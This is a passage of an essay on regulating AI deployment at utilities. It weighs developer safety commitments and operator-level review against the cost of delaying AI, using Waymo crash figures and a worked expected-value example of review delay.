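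The voluntary commitments apply to AI developers. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. These measures could make models more reliable, but they would not require anyone to examine how a particular utility uses the models.

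The operator's own management is therefore the only body that can refuse to connect most software that forecasts demand, plans maintenance or searches manuals, and often software that advises a control room. The nine national agencies' joint guidance has no legal force. A company can still write a safety case and let somebody outside the project reject it, as some of the better offshore operators might have done without a law requiring it. But the managers who want the savings from an AI may also decide whether the evidence is good enough.

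### The cost of waiting

The case for lighter rules starts with the harm that existing systems already do. Manual dosing at Hwaseong, for example, was slow to respond when the water changed. If an AI does this job better, every month of review leaves customers with the worse method. Waymo's record suggests how much harm a delay can do. Its cars had 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so if that difference held elsewhere, delaying 100 million miles of driving would mean about 310 more injury crashes.

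Safety work also uses money and skilled people that could reduce other risks. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many people see assurance as slowing innovation, and they hope that starting it early in the design will make it quicker. The offshore manager who had to write separate cases for identical installations had a good argument for reusing the common parts. An operator adding a tool that only searches manuals should not need the evidence that a reactor's protection system needs.

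Suppose manual control causes one serious incident every 20 years at a plant, and an AI would halve that rate. Delaying the connection for a two-year review would then lead to an average of 0.05 additional incidents. The review would still be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-20 chance of preventing an equally serious incident that the AI would otherwise cause. If the AI could cause an incident ten times as bad, a chance above one in 200 would be enough.

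The operator rarely knows these numbers before connecting the AI. Waymo could measure its benefit because crashes are frequent and its cars had driven millions of miles, but a water company may go decades without the kind of incident it fears. The case for speed is therefore strongest when the existing risk is large and well measured, and when an AI's mistakes would be small and easy to reverse. It is weakest for a function whose failure could cut off service to a city, because a supplier's estimate of the benefit may be the only evidence available.

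Operators can keep the review and still avoid some of the delay by letting the AI only advise staff at first or by starting with a limited release. Customers then get part of the benefit early, and the trial produces data that the operator could not have obtained by waiting.
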